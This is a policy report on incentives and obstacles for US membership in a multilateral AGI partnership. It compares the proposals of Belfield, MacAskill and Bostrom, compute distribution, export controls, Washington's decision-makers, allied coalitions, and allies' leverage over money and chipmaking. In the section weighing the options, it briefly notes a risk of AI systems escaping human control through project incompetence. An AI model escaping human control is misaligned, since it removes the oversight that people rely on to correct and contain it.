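# Persuading the United States to Join a Multilateral AGI Partnership: Incentives and Obstacles

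## What a multilateral AGI partnership is

A multilateral AGI partnership is a project in which several governments fund and jointly oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). No such project exists. Private companies, most of the leading ones American, build the most capable AI systems. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that he knew of no national government or international organisation running an effort at that level.

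Researchers have drawn up several plans for a partnership, one of which includes the text of a treaty. They worry that a single government or company with AGI could gain overwhelming power, and that rivals racing to build it would skimp on safety and security. Most of the plans depend on the United States, which hosts most of the world's AI computing power. It could build AGI without its allies or leave the work to its companies.

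### Basic terms

AGI is, roughly, AI that can do essentially all economically useful thinking work about as well as capable people, though definitions vary. The philosopher William MacAskill sets a high bar in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for the research group Forethought. His AGI can do nearly every useful job a human can do, at any level of expertise, and cost less than a human would. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield plans for "advanced AI", meaning everything from the largest current systems up to AGI.

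Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Analysts measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 AI chip. To convert another chip, they divide its peak operations per second by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit but cautions that it leaves out memory and software, which also affect a chip's usefulness.

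Training a model produces its weights, the numbers it learns. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a partnership with sites in several countries would have to protect them at every site that held a full copy.

A frontier training run is the training of a model at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. As that level rises, so does the amount of compute used to define a frontier run. Belfield set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in 2024, about five times his figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. MacAskill's 2026 draft treaty would require members to get the project's approval for any run above 10^27 FLOP. Belfield thought a run of about 10^29 FLOP was possible by 2030. The data centre would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He reasons that if costs rise this much, only the biggest companies,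 states and groups of states can stay at the frontier. He adds that his plans lose much of their point if more compute stops producing better models.

### US export controls

Two sets of US rules would govern what American members could share with foreign ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, including AI chips. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and the technical data behind them. Under both sets of rules, an export can take place within the United States. If a laboratory in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export, and the laboratory may need a licence. A joint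 project with staff of several nationalities could make deemed exports every working day.

The rules on chips change often. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, BIS issued a rule on 16 November 2026 requiring a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute.

### Projects that several governments would run

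Belfield proposes a US-led partnership between governments and companies. Its members would include allies such as Britain, the EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and firms such as Nvidia and OpenAI. They would pool money and resources, build very large clusters of chips and use them for frontier training runs. His closest analogy is the F-35 fighter, a US-led programme in which allies share the cost and receive graded access. He expects the US government to notify or consult the other members and then decide without a vote. An ally that disliked the decision could object or ultimately withdraw. He rules out a joint project with China because frontier AI has great military value and the risk of espionage would be too high.

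MacAskill's version is more formally structured. The founding members would be the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence) and four countries important to chip making: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invest in a new organisation modelled on Intelsat, the satellite body that the United States and its partners set up in the 1960s. Members would vote in proportion to their stakes, with the United States holding a narrow majority. The organisation would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI, and members would give up frontier training outside it. China could join later as an ordinary member.

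The two plans differ most in how much say the allies get. Forethought's definition of an international AGI project requires meaningful oversight by several governments. Belfield's plan barely meets that definition, because allies can complain and leave but cannot outvote anyone.

A project of allies without the United States is also possible in theory. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for one among "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that cannot reach the frontier alone. Belfield regards such a project as very much second best, because the allies would rather join an American one and those in East Asia rely on the United States for their defence.

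MacAskill also considers a United Nations project open to everyone, including China. Bostrom doubts that the governments and investors who hold power now would fund a UN project. He also expects it to move slowly, and asks how it would keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. Some authors would confine all the most powerful training to one international laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several such schemes, including a Multinational AGI Consortium that alone would develop models above 10^24 FLOP. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 exceeded that threshold about twentyfold in 2023, so the consortium would have to take over work that companies already do.

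### Alternatives that keep control in the United States

The US government could run its own project, often called a Manhattan Project for AI after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Belfield thinks full nationalisation is very unlikely, because the government would have to buy the AI companies at market price, for trillions of dollars, or expropriate them and fight the lawsuits.

A partnership could also leave development to private companies and regulate them, which would require less change than any of the other arrangements. The rules might require a risk assessment before each frontier training run, security standards for model weights, and independent tests before release.

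Bostrom's open global investment lies close to it. AI companies would stay private property under US law, but people and governments everywhere could buy into them. In his fullest example a single listed company, "AGI Corp", leads the field, and it issues three kinds of share:

- Class A shares carry one vote each, and anyone in the world may buy them.
- Class B shares carry ten votes each, and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI may buy them.
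- Class C shares carry 1,000 votes each, fall under the same restriction, and could go to key parties as founders' shares.

The numbers are illustrative, as is a possible cap of 20% for any one country. The US government would keep its power to block unsafe products and halt development. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Some data centres would be abroad, where host governments could seize them if the US broke these promises.

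Bostrom gives three reasons for the model. Property law is old and better tested than a new international body would be. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal interest in leaving the company alone. The arrangement could also start at once, since Alphabet and Meta are already publicly traded.

He also argues that it would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership, compared with about 0.96 for a US project in which every American had an equal stake and no foreigner had any. The difference is small, and the comparison assumes that people would hold AGI shares in the same pattern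 as other shares. It also measures financial stakes better than control, because founders' shares with 1,000 votes each could leave decisions to very few people.

Open global investment gives an allied government a share of a company's profits and some shareholder votes, but no say in US government decisions about what the company may build or sell abroad. Bostrom accepts that Washington might restrict sales abroad. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government panel, can already block foreign buyers from taking a controlling stake, and sometimes a smaller stake, in a defence company. Bostrom proposes the model tentatively, as an option to compare with the rest.

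### How Belfield and MacAskill weigh the options

Belfield ranks a private project, a national project and a US-led allied project on seven properties. A "legitimate" project follows a process that people can accept as fair and spreads the benefits widely. A "secure" project protects the system from theft, and a "safe" one tests it to prevent catastrophic accidents. A "non-adversarial" project avoids a harmful race, and a "peaceful" one avoids provoking instability or war. Misuse means that the developer uses AI against people's rights, for instance to erode democracy. A "feasible" project has a fair chance of happening.

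| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure | National | Allied | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
| Hard to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

The allied project ranks first on five properties, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, not measurements, and he gives a sentence or two of argument for each. He writes that the field has no consensus on the matter and that he wants to contribute to the debate, not settle it. The ranks also don't show whether the allied project is slightly or vastly safer than a national one. Counting first places doesn't make sense either, because if a project is too infeasible to start, its ranks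 on the other six properties don't matter.

The pros and cons MacAskill lists for an international project depend on the alternative it is compared with. He thinks an international project would constrain any single country more than a US government project would, and so lower the risk of a dictatorship that rests on AI. It would also be more legitimate and more likely to share benefits by formal agreement. Combining several countries' resources might give it a longer lead, and so time to pause at dangerous moments. He lists bureaucracy as a drawback, because slower decisions could let competitors catch up and incompetent ones could end in disaster, even in AI systems escaping human control. Secrets would also be harder to keep with more participants.

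Compared with regulated companies, a single project with a monopoly on AGI would face less pressure to race, and governments could help it guard the weights. But it would also concentrate more power, which someone may abuse, and it may innovate less. A UN project would be more legitimate than a coalition of democracies and more likely to include China, whose participation would lower the risk of a race or a conflict. MacAskill still prefers the coalition because he considers it more feasible, less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council and less generous to authoritarian states.

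These too are tentative judgements. MacAskill calls the note a work in progress, and his main doubts about the option he prefers are how unusual it would be, how well it would make decisions, and whether it would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. He and Belfield both think an allied project would be less secure than a purely American one but more secure than private companies. Since both favour an allied project, their admission that it would leak more than a national one deserves more weight than their praise of it.

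Several of the advantages on MacAskill's list would also look like disadvantages to the US government. A check on the power of any single country is, in practice, a check on the United States, and a formal agreement to share benefits would oblige it to give some away. These disadvantages account for much of the difficulty that both authors discuss as a matter of feasibility.

### Why US membership matters

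According to Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the United States had AI compute equivalent to about 1,079,000 H100s, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) had 79,000 combined. On those figures, the United States had nearly fourteen times as much as those six countries together.

The ratios are more useful than the counts, which total about 1.4 million H100-equivalents and cover only a small part of the world's chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total more than ten times as large three months later, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. The counts are least complete for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in data from Epoch AI, a research group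 that tracks AI hardware, are lower bounds. ChinaTalk estimates China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, twelve times the October count, but this estimate includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad and could be far off in either direction.

The American share of AI compute, by contrast, is similar however analysts measure it. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15%. A newer estimate from customs records, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States by October 2026, and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

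A partnership without the United States would therefore begin far behind American companies. It also could not achieve what MacAskill most wants from one, which is at least a short monopoly on AGI development, so that the project can slow down when the work becomes dangerous. No group of countries can hold that monopoly while the United States, which owns nearly three-quarters of the compute, continues developing AGI outside the partnership.

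The United States is weaker in manufacturing. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and Belfield notes that other parts of the supply chain are in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

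## Who decides in Washington, and what it already offers allies

The United States could join a partnership only if the President agreed, several departments cooperated, and the AI companies either consented or were compelled by law. Nearly all the officials involved want the country to stay ahead in AI, though they disagree about how freely to sell American technology abroad. Washington already invites allies to buy American AI and to help protect its supply chains, but it has not offered to build AI jointly with them.

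### The President and the Super Intelligence Force

President Donald Trump describes AI as a race between two countries. After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he told reporters that the United States was first, China was second and nobody else was close. "Whoever wins SI wins," he added, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use for AI, including ordinary AI. If only two countries can win the race, allies are more useful as suppliers, customers and investors than as fellow developers.

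Trump also cares about money. He told Fox News after the summit that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value. In August 2025 he announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to China if they gave the US government 15% of the revenue, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. So he has been willing to trade access to American technology for payment, even with a rival. Allies might get further with him by offering investment than by offering shared oversight.

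On 4 October 2026 he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the country in the lead. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the group
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the defence under secretary for research and engineering
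- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal workforce

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom CNN leaves out. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

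The Force's powers are unclear. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that Trump's announcement gave it no stated authority or deadline. But STL.News, citing Reuters, reports that it has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government. That period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The recommendations could give allies an early sign of whether Washington would consider a government-led project. But none of the four leaders on CNN's list runs foreign policy or export licensing, so allies would still have to persuade the departments that do.

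### The departments

The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has said publicly that it did not act alone on its latest chip rule. Its press release of 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President. Agencies do not usually credit others with writing the rules they administer. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the wording as a sign that the agencies were split over whether to issue the rule. That is an inference, since BIS did not explain the wording and defended the rule in the rest of the release.

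Commerce both restricts American technology and promotes it. A joint AGI project would bring these two tasks into conflict, because the allies that the United States wants as customers would gain access to the technology it protects most closely. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced both tasks through a decade of policy in a spring 2026 analysis. The restrictions it lists are the 2018 export control law, the Biden administration's October 2022 limits on advanced chips, and the administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI compute. The efforts to promote American technology include a 2018 digital infrastructure programme and a 2022 minerals partnership.

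The Treasury has become central to AI policy under Bessent, who handles the talks with China described below. He told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", and that keeping American laboratories at the frontier was the best defence against attacks using Chinese models. His department also chairs the committee that reviews foreign investment, so it would have a say if allied governments wanted to buy stakes in American AI companies.

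The State Department runs Pax Silica, the main AI coalition with allies, under Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. The department also administers the arms export rules (ITAR), which could apply to military parts of a joint project.

Michael's job at the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, is to maintain American military superiority in technology, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. On 30 September 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to develop military AI and drones. Defence officials would probably want assurance that allies could neither delay military uses of a shared system nor see all of them. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. A government-led project might need the department's secure sites and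 experience of guarding secrets.

The departments also disagree about China. The Atlantic Council found a range of opinion within the administration and a wide range among technology investors and executives on the American right. Some of them see China as a market, others as a competitor or as the United States' greatest adversary. A partnership that gave its members a common China policy would force Washington to choose between these views.

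### The companies

The government cannot contribute the leading American models to a partnership because it doesn't own them. It would have to hire the companies, buy the models or obtain the power to take them.

Executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what their models can do. According to El Cronista, signing was voluntary and the accord seems to have no legal force. Trump presented it as the industry policing itself. At the time he ruled out federal AI regulation, although some of the industry's leaders had asked for it. By November he had softened that position, as his remarks to Fox News show.

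Some people in the companies want a change of course. In an essay published on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path". But an executive can hold these views without wanting to give his company's models to a group of governments. A company would also weigh what it could lose, including its lead over rivals and its freedom to choose customers.

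Even if an American company is willing to sign a contract with allies, they still depend on the US government to let the company honour it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable its two newest models for all foreign nationals, according to The National, an Emirati newspaper. Trump had earlier ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to remove protections from its technology.

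### Congress

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that members of both parties have taken a closer interest in the security risks of exporting chips and renting out their computing power. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that in early December Congress was adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would further restrict what the Dutch company ASML may sell and service in China, and the Netherlands and France strongly oppose it. Congress is thus prepared to press allies on exports even when they object.

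Lawmakers disagree more about regulation at home, where some want a hands-off approach and others want rules. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills in June 2026 to keep human judgement and accountability in military uses of AI, and neither had passed by late November. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, went much further and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. If Congress adopted her position, a joint project would probably have to stop too, unless its members confined it to safety research. Kelly's concern is easier to reconcile with a partnership, whose terms could require human control of military decisions.

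### What allies can already get

American offers to allies can be judged on four points. *Supply* means being able to buy chips and other equipment. *Access* means being able to use the most capable models. A *share in development* means that an ally's researchers or companies help build those models. A *vote* means a binding say in what the project builds or releases.

The table applies these tests to three offers. The American AI exports programme helps American companies sell AI abroad. The *Pax Silica Declaration* is the founding text of Pax Silica, the US-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains. Ten of the group's members signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026.

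| Offer | Supply | Access | Share in development | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI exports programme | Purchases, subject to export controls | Purchases of American services | Foreign firms apparently excluded from the selling consortia | None |
| Pax Silica Declaration | A promise to try | A promise to try | Encouragement to partner, but no joint project | None |
| San Francisco Declaration | A proposed working group | No specific commitment | None | None |

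#### The AI exports programme

Trump ordered the exports programme in July 2025. The Commerce Department runs it, and consortia of companies propose "full-stack" packages of the chips, cloud services and models a customer needs. Also in July 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said he wanted the entire world to run on American AI, so that the United States would become "the ecosystem of choice globally".

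Members of Pax Silica get what the Atlantic Council calls "concierge" help with buying American AI products. When Commerce asked industry for advice on the programme, some respondents suggested letting trusted foreign vendors join the consortia. But foreign firms still appear to be ineligible, which the Atlantic Council thinks makes the programme less attractive to partners. In February 2026 Kratsios announced a National Champions Initiative to integrate partner countries' companies into the American stack. This came closer to giving partners a share in development, but Commerce did not mention the initiative in the guidance it issued the next month.

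The Gulf deals are the clearest example of the programme's approach. American agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, worth many billions of dollars, put American chips, cloud companies and models at the centre of both countries' AI plans. According to CSET, the United States in return gains export markets, keeps Chinese suppliers out of important infrastructure and attracts Gulf capital for American-led AI development. CSET warns that without proper oversight and continued American leverage, the projects could use American technology without serving American strategy. The deals also show that Washington will supply a country that is neither a democracy nor a treaty ally if it brings enough money.

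#### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, lists the first signatories as the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. KBS World's *Pax Silica* also includes Britain, and reports that the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended without signing.

In the Atlantic Council's view, Washington has chosen members largely for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has critical minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and capital. By spring 2026 the group had eleven members. Taiwan and the Netherlands are both vital to chip making (the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print chips), but they took part as partners without signing.

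The group then grew quickly. The European Union, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined in June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), a Swedish report that cites the Financial Times. The National's list from the same month has 20 countries and the EU. At the same event, 35 countries signed a looser declaration about the opportunities of AI.

In the founding declaration, members encourage partnerships on several parts of the technology supply chain, including "frontier foundation models", the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also say they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Of the three offers, this comes closest to a joint AGI project, but the members promise only to try. The declaration contains no budget, no list of what each country will receive and no procedure for making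 decisions.

Joint development would require much more practical cooperation. The Atlantic Council recommended that member countries sign an agreement letting skilled workers move easily between them, recognize each other's qualifications and run joint training. It had chip engineers and power-plant operators in mind, but a shared AI laboratory would need similar arrangements for its researchers.

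#### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the EU did not sign. The number seems not to have changed since. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), from the little-known news site Bureaucracy Times, still put it at ten on 3 December.

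Only five of MacAskill's nine proposed founding members signed. Germany and the Netherlands belong to Pax Silica but did not sign, and Canada and New Zealand are missing even from The National's list of members. A partnership built on the San Francisco group would also include Qatar and the Emirates, which would not be founders of MacAskill's group of democracies.

The State Department's announcement, which Tulsa Today reprinted with the full text, sets out what the ten agreed. They adopted common definitions of the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" on which AI supply chains depend. Sensitive technologies include knowledge and software whose theft or unauthorised transfer could give an adversary a military advantage. The signatories called their protection a shared task and resolved to set up working groups. The announcement proposes five:

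- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

Shared definitions could help a later partnership, whose members would have to agree on what to keep secret. The group on security and resilience might also give them practice in protecting models together. But the text gives the groups no power to bind governments and includes no plan to train a model.

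The sums are small by the standards of frontier AI. Bureaucracy Times mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and asks how the governments would pay for them. The fund would be about a thousandth or less of what Belfield expects a single frontier training site to cost by 2030.

Some members nonetheless describe the declaration as a gain in independence. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, called it "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which countries protect their technology through alliances, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. Pax Silica membership may help a country obtain American technology, but it doesn't guarantee supply. On the day of the signing, BIS released its chip rule, which created new obstacles for three of the ten signatories. According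 to Holland & Knight, the rule adds licence requirements, with exceptions, for chips going to Singapore and the Emirates, and denies Israeli chip designers an "authorized" status open to designers in many other allied countries.

### American dominance and global rules

American officials see no conflict between partnership and dominance. When The National asked about the restrictions on Anthropic, a State Department representative replied that the United States could both ensure its technological dominance and protect critical technologies, and that Pax Silica was "built exactly on that understanding". Helberg said that Washington had been careful about releasing its most advanced models so that friends and partners would not come under attack. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, by contrast, grouped the United States with China, saying in Paris in December that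 both had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year.

Trump has been blunter about international rules, saying that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. MacAskill's draft treaty, which limits large training runs, would probably count as such regulation. Belfield's plan would be easier to defend to Trump because it leaves the decisions to Washington. None of these official statements directly addresses a joint AGI project, and opposing global regulation does not necessarily mean opposing a project under American leadership.

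### The talks with China

Washington has started negotiating with China over AI while building a coalition partly meant to compete with it. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November on the technology's risks and benefits. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency system for the two countries to notify each other of serious incidents. According to people who briefed Reuters, the system was not yet operating in mid-November, and senior officials were still relying mainly on direct contact.

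Before the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that the two sides would also work out how to share methods of testing advanced AI. Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA notes that the two governments did not put this in a written statement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more broadly that Xi called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Without a text or a way to check compliance, it is hard to know what either side has promised.

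The talks set no limit on the race. Bessent called the competition and the military understanding "two very different" matters, and said that the United States would go on restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed groupings in AI and divisions along ideological lines. China would probably object to a partnership of US allies for the same reasons, and Washington would have to consider whether forming one would put the new talks at risk.

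Still, the talks suggest which kinds of cooperation this administration finds easiest. Warnings about incidents and shared testing methods leave each country in charge of its own models, and the United States could offer its allies the same without giving up much. Joint development would require much more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September Trump said he would rather not "integrate" with China, because the United States led by at least a year and a country in the lead does not open up its work. He was speaking about a rival and may trust allies more, but his reason also applies to them, since they are even further behind.

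## What allies can offer the United States or withhold from it

A joint AGI project would need money, chips, researchers and power for its data centres, and US allies have some of each. They are also large markets for American AI, and their participation might make a project look less threatening to rivals. In his Forethought note, MacAskill treats these assets as "carrots" when allies offer them and "sticks" when allies threaten to withhold them. A threat is persuasive if the United States could not soon replace what it lost and believed that the ally would follow through. Many such threats are hard to believe because allies depend on American military protection and on American technology inside their own products.

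### Money

MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. In his plan, founding members would invest in proportion to their shares in the project, which would divide a bill of that size as follows:

| Shareholder | Share | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $520 billion |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | $150 billion |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% | $230 billion |
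| All countries in good standing | 10% | Apparently nothing |

Countries in good standing are those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. If they get their shares free, the other investors have to contribute another $100 billion. If those investors split that sum in proportion to their shares, the American payment would rise to about $578 billion and the other founders' payment to $167 billion.

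The other founders' $150 billion is small compared with what American companies already spend. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The allied contribution would cover about eleven weeks of that. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) projects that these four companies and Oracle will spend more than $700 billion, much of it on AI.

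Washington doesn't need allied money for the data centres that companies are building now. The case for it is stronger for the kind of project MacAskill has in mind, with training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen and a developer free to stop for months at dangerous moments. The $725 billion belongs to four competitors, and none of them could put the whole sum into one run. Belfield describes a corporate investment of hundreds of billions in a single cluster and run as "betting the company". Shareholders who took that bet would probably not welcome long pauses. Governments would be likely to borrow for such a project, he adds, and spreading the debt across several treasuries might lower the interest.

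Allies could easily withhold money, but threatening to do so would give them little bargaining power, even if the project cost a trillion dollars. The United States could sell shares to private investors, including foreign ones, without giving any foreign government a vote. A trillion dollars is also a high estimate. Abecassis and colleagues cite Belfield's figures for 2030, which are $10 billion to $100 billion for a training run and $100 billion to $1 trillion for the cluster it runs on. One large American company could cover costs near the bottom of those ranges by itself. The allies might also fail to raise their share, since the most plausible European and national schemes could provide only tens of billions, according to Brookings.

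### Chipmaking

Allies are strongest in chipmaking. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It is expanding its factories but will probably still struggle to meet demand, according to *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* from RUSI, a London defence think tank. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. South Korea is a leading producer of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors, and Japan supplies materials and production equipment.

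The United States could not replace these suppliers within a few years. Belfield is unsure how much of the supply chain American subsidies will bring back to the country, and notes that TSMC plans to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan. Abecassis and colleagues cite a figure of more than $500 billion over 20 years, with continuing subsidies, to return chipmaking to the United States.

China can make advanced chips without ASML's EUV machines, but at higher cost and with lower yields. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) recounts how the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked the company's first EUV sale to China in 2019. Chinese chipmakers turned to older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, exposing each wafer several times. This works well enough for Huawei to produce its AI processors.

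Congress now wants the Netherlands to go further. The MATCH Act would stop deliveries to China and end maintenance, software updates and spare parts for the machines already there. In theory, the Dutch government could do the same to the factories that make American companies' chips. Ending service for machines already in use would disrupt production sooner than an embargo on new ones, which would take effect slowly as factories failed to expand.

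But the Netherlands has strong reasons not to embargo American chip production. ASML would lose much of its business, because it has almost no customers at home. In 2026 it had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe, according to DCD's *ASML's revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*. Washington could also retaliate through the American technology inside ASML's machines. The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. After that, the Commerce Department could claim authority over foreign machines that contain US technology, much as the foreign direct product rule already lets it control some goods made abroad with American technology.

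The Dutch response to the bill suggests that an ally will object strongly but stop well short of cutting off American chipmakers. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). His government also told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). If the bill passes, Sjoerdsma plans to ask the Trump administration not to enforce it. He said that the Netherlands and the EU would also consider whether they needed countermeasures (Bakolia, *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle as Netherlands Vows to Resist*).

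A threat from Taiwan would be even harder to believe, because it relies on the United States for its defence against China. Belfield doubts that East Asian allies that lost American protection would provide for their own defence, or that Britain or France would step in. The same reasoning applies to South Korean memory and Japanese materials.

MacAskill also considers a threat to supply China instead. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales of €44 billion to €45 billion to come from China, so it has roughly €9 billion a year to protect there. Reiners (2026) points out in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that European governments do not share Washington's interest in undermining Chinese AI, and that the EU benefits when Chinese models compete with American ones. He warns that forcing Europe to copy American policy would strengthen anti-American politicians. A gradual loss of cooperation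 is therefore a more realistic danger for the United States than a sudden embargo.

Chipmaking is worth more as an offer. MacAskill suggests that allies could give American buyers priority for chips, promise fixed quantities, or sell the most advanced chips only to the joint project. Governments could also place orders large enough for ASML and TSMC to expand, and require stronger cyber-defences at both. American companies can already buy chips by contract, but a contract cannot make a foreign government block sales to everyone else. The MATCH Act is an attempt to get part of that exclusivity through pressure. If the pressure works, Washington has less reason to give allies votes in a joint project in exchange for the same thing.

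### Researchers

According to Abecassis and colleagues, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. They took the 100 most-cited people listed under "machine learning" on Google Scholar on 25 October 2025 and looked up their public biographies. The count includes anyone from a third country who now works in the United States or China.

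This method makes the allies look stronger than they are. A French researcher who has spent 20 years at a company in California still counts towards the 87. The total does not show how many of the 87 live in the United States, or how many come from countries that nobody has proposed as members. Citations also build up over a career, so a list based on them favours senior academics over younger engineers who train models inside companies and publish little.

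Abecassis and colleagues have better evidence that top researchers matter. They argue that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of compute and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. They believe allied countries could persuade many of their own top researchers to return by offering good salaries, an ethical mission and enough chips.

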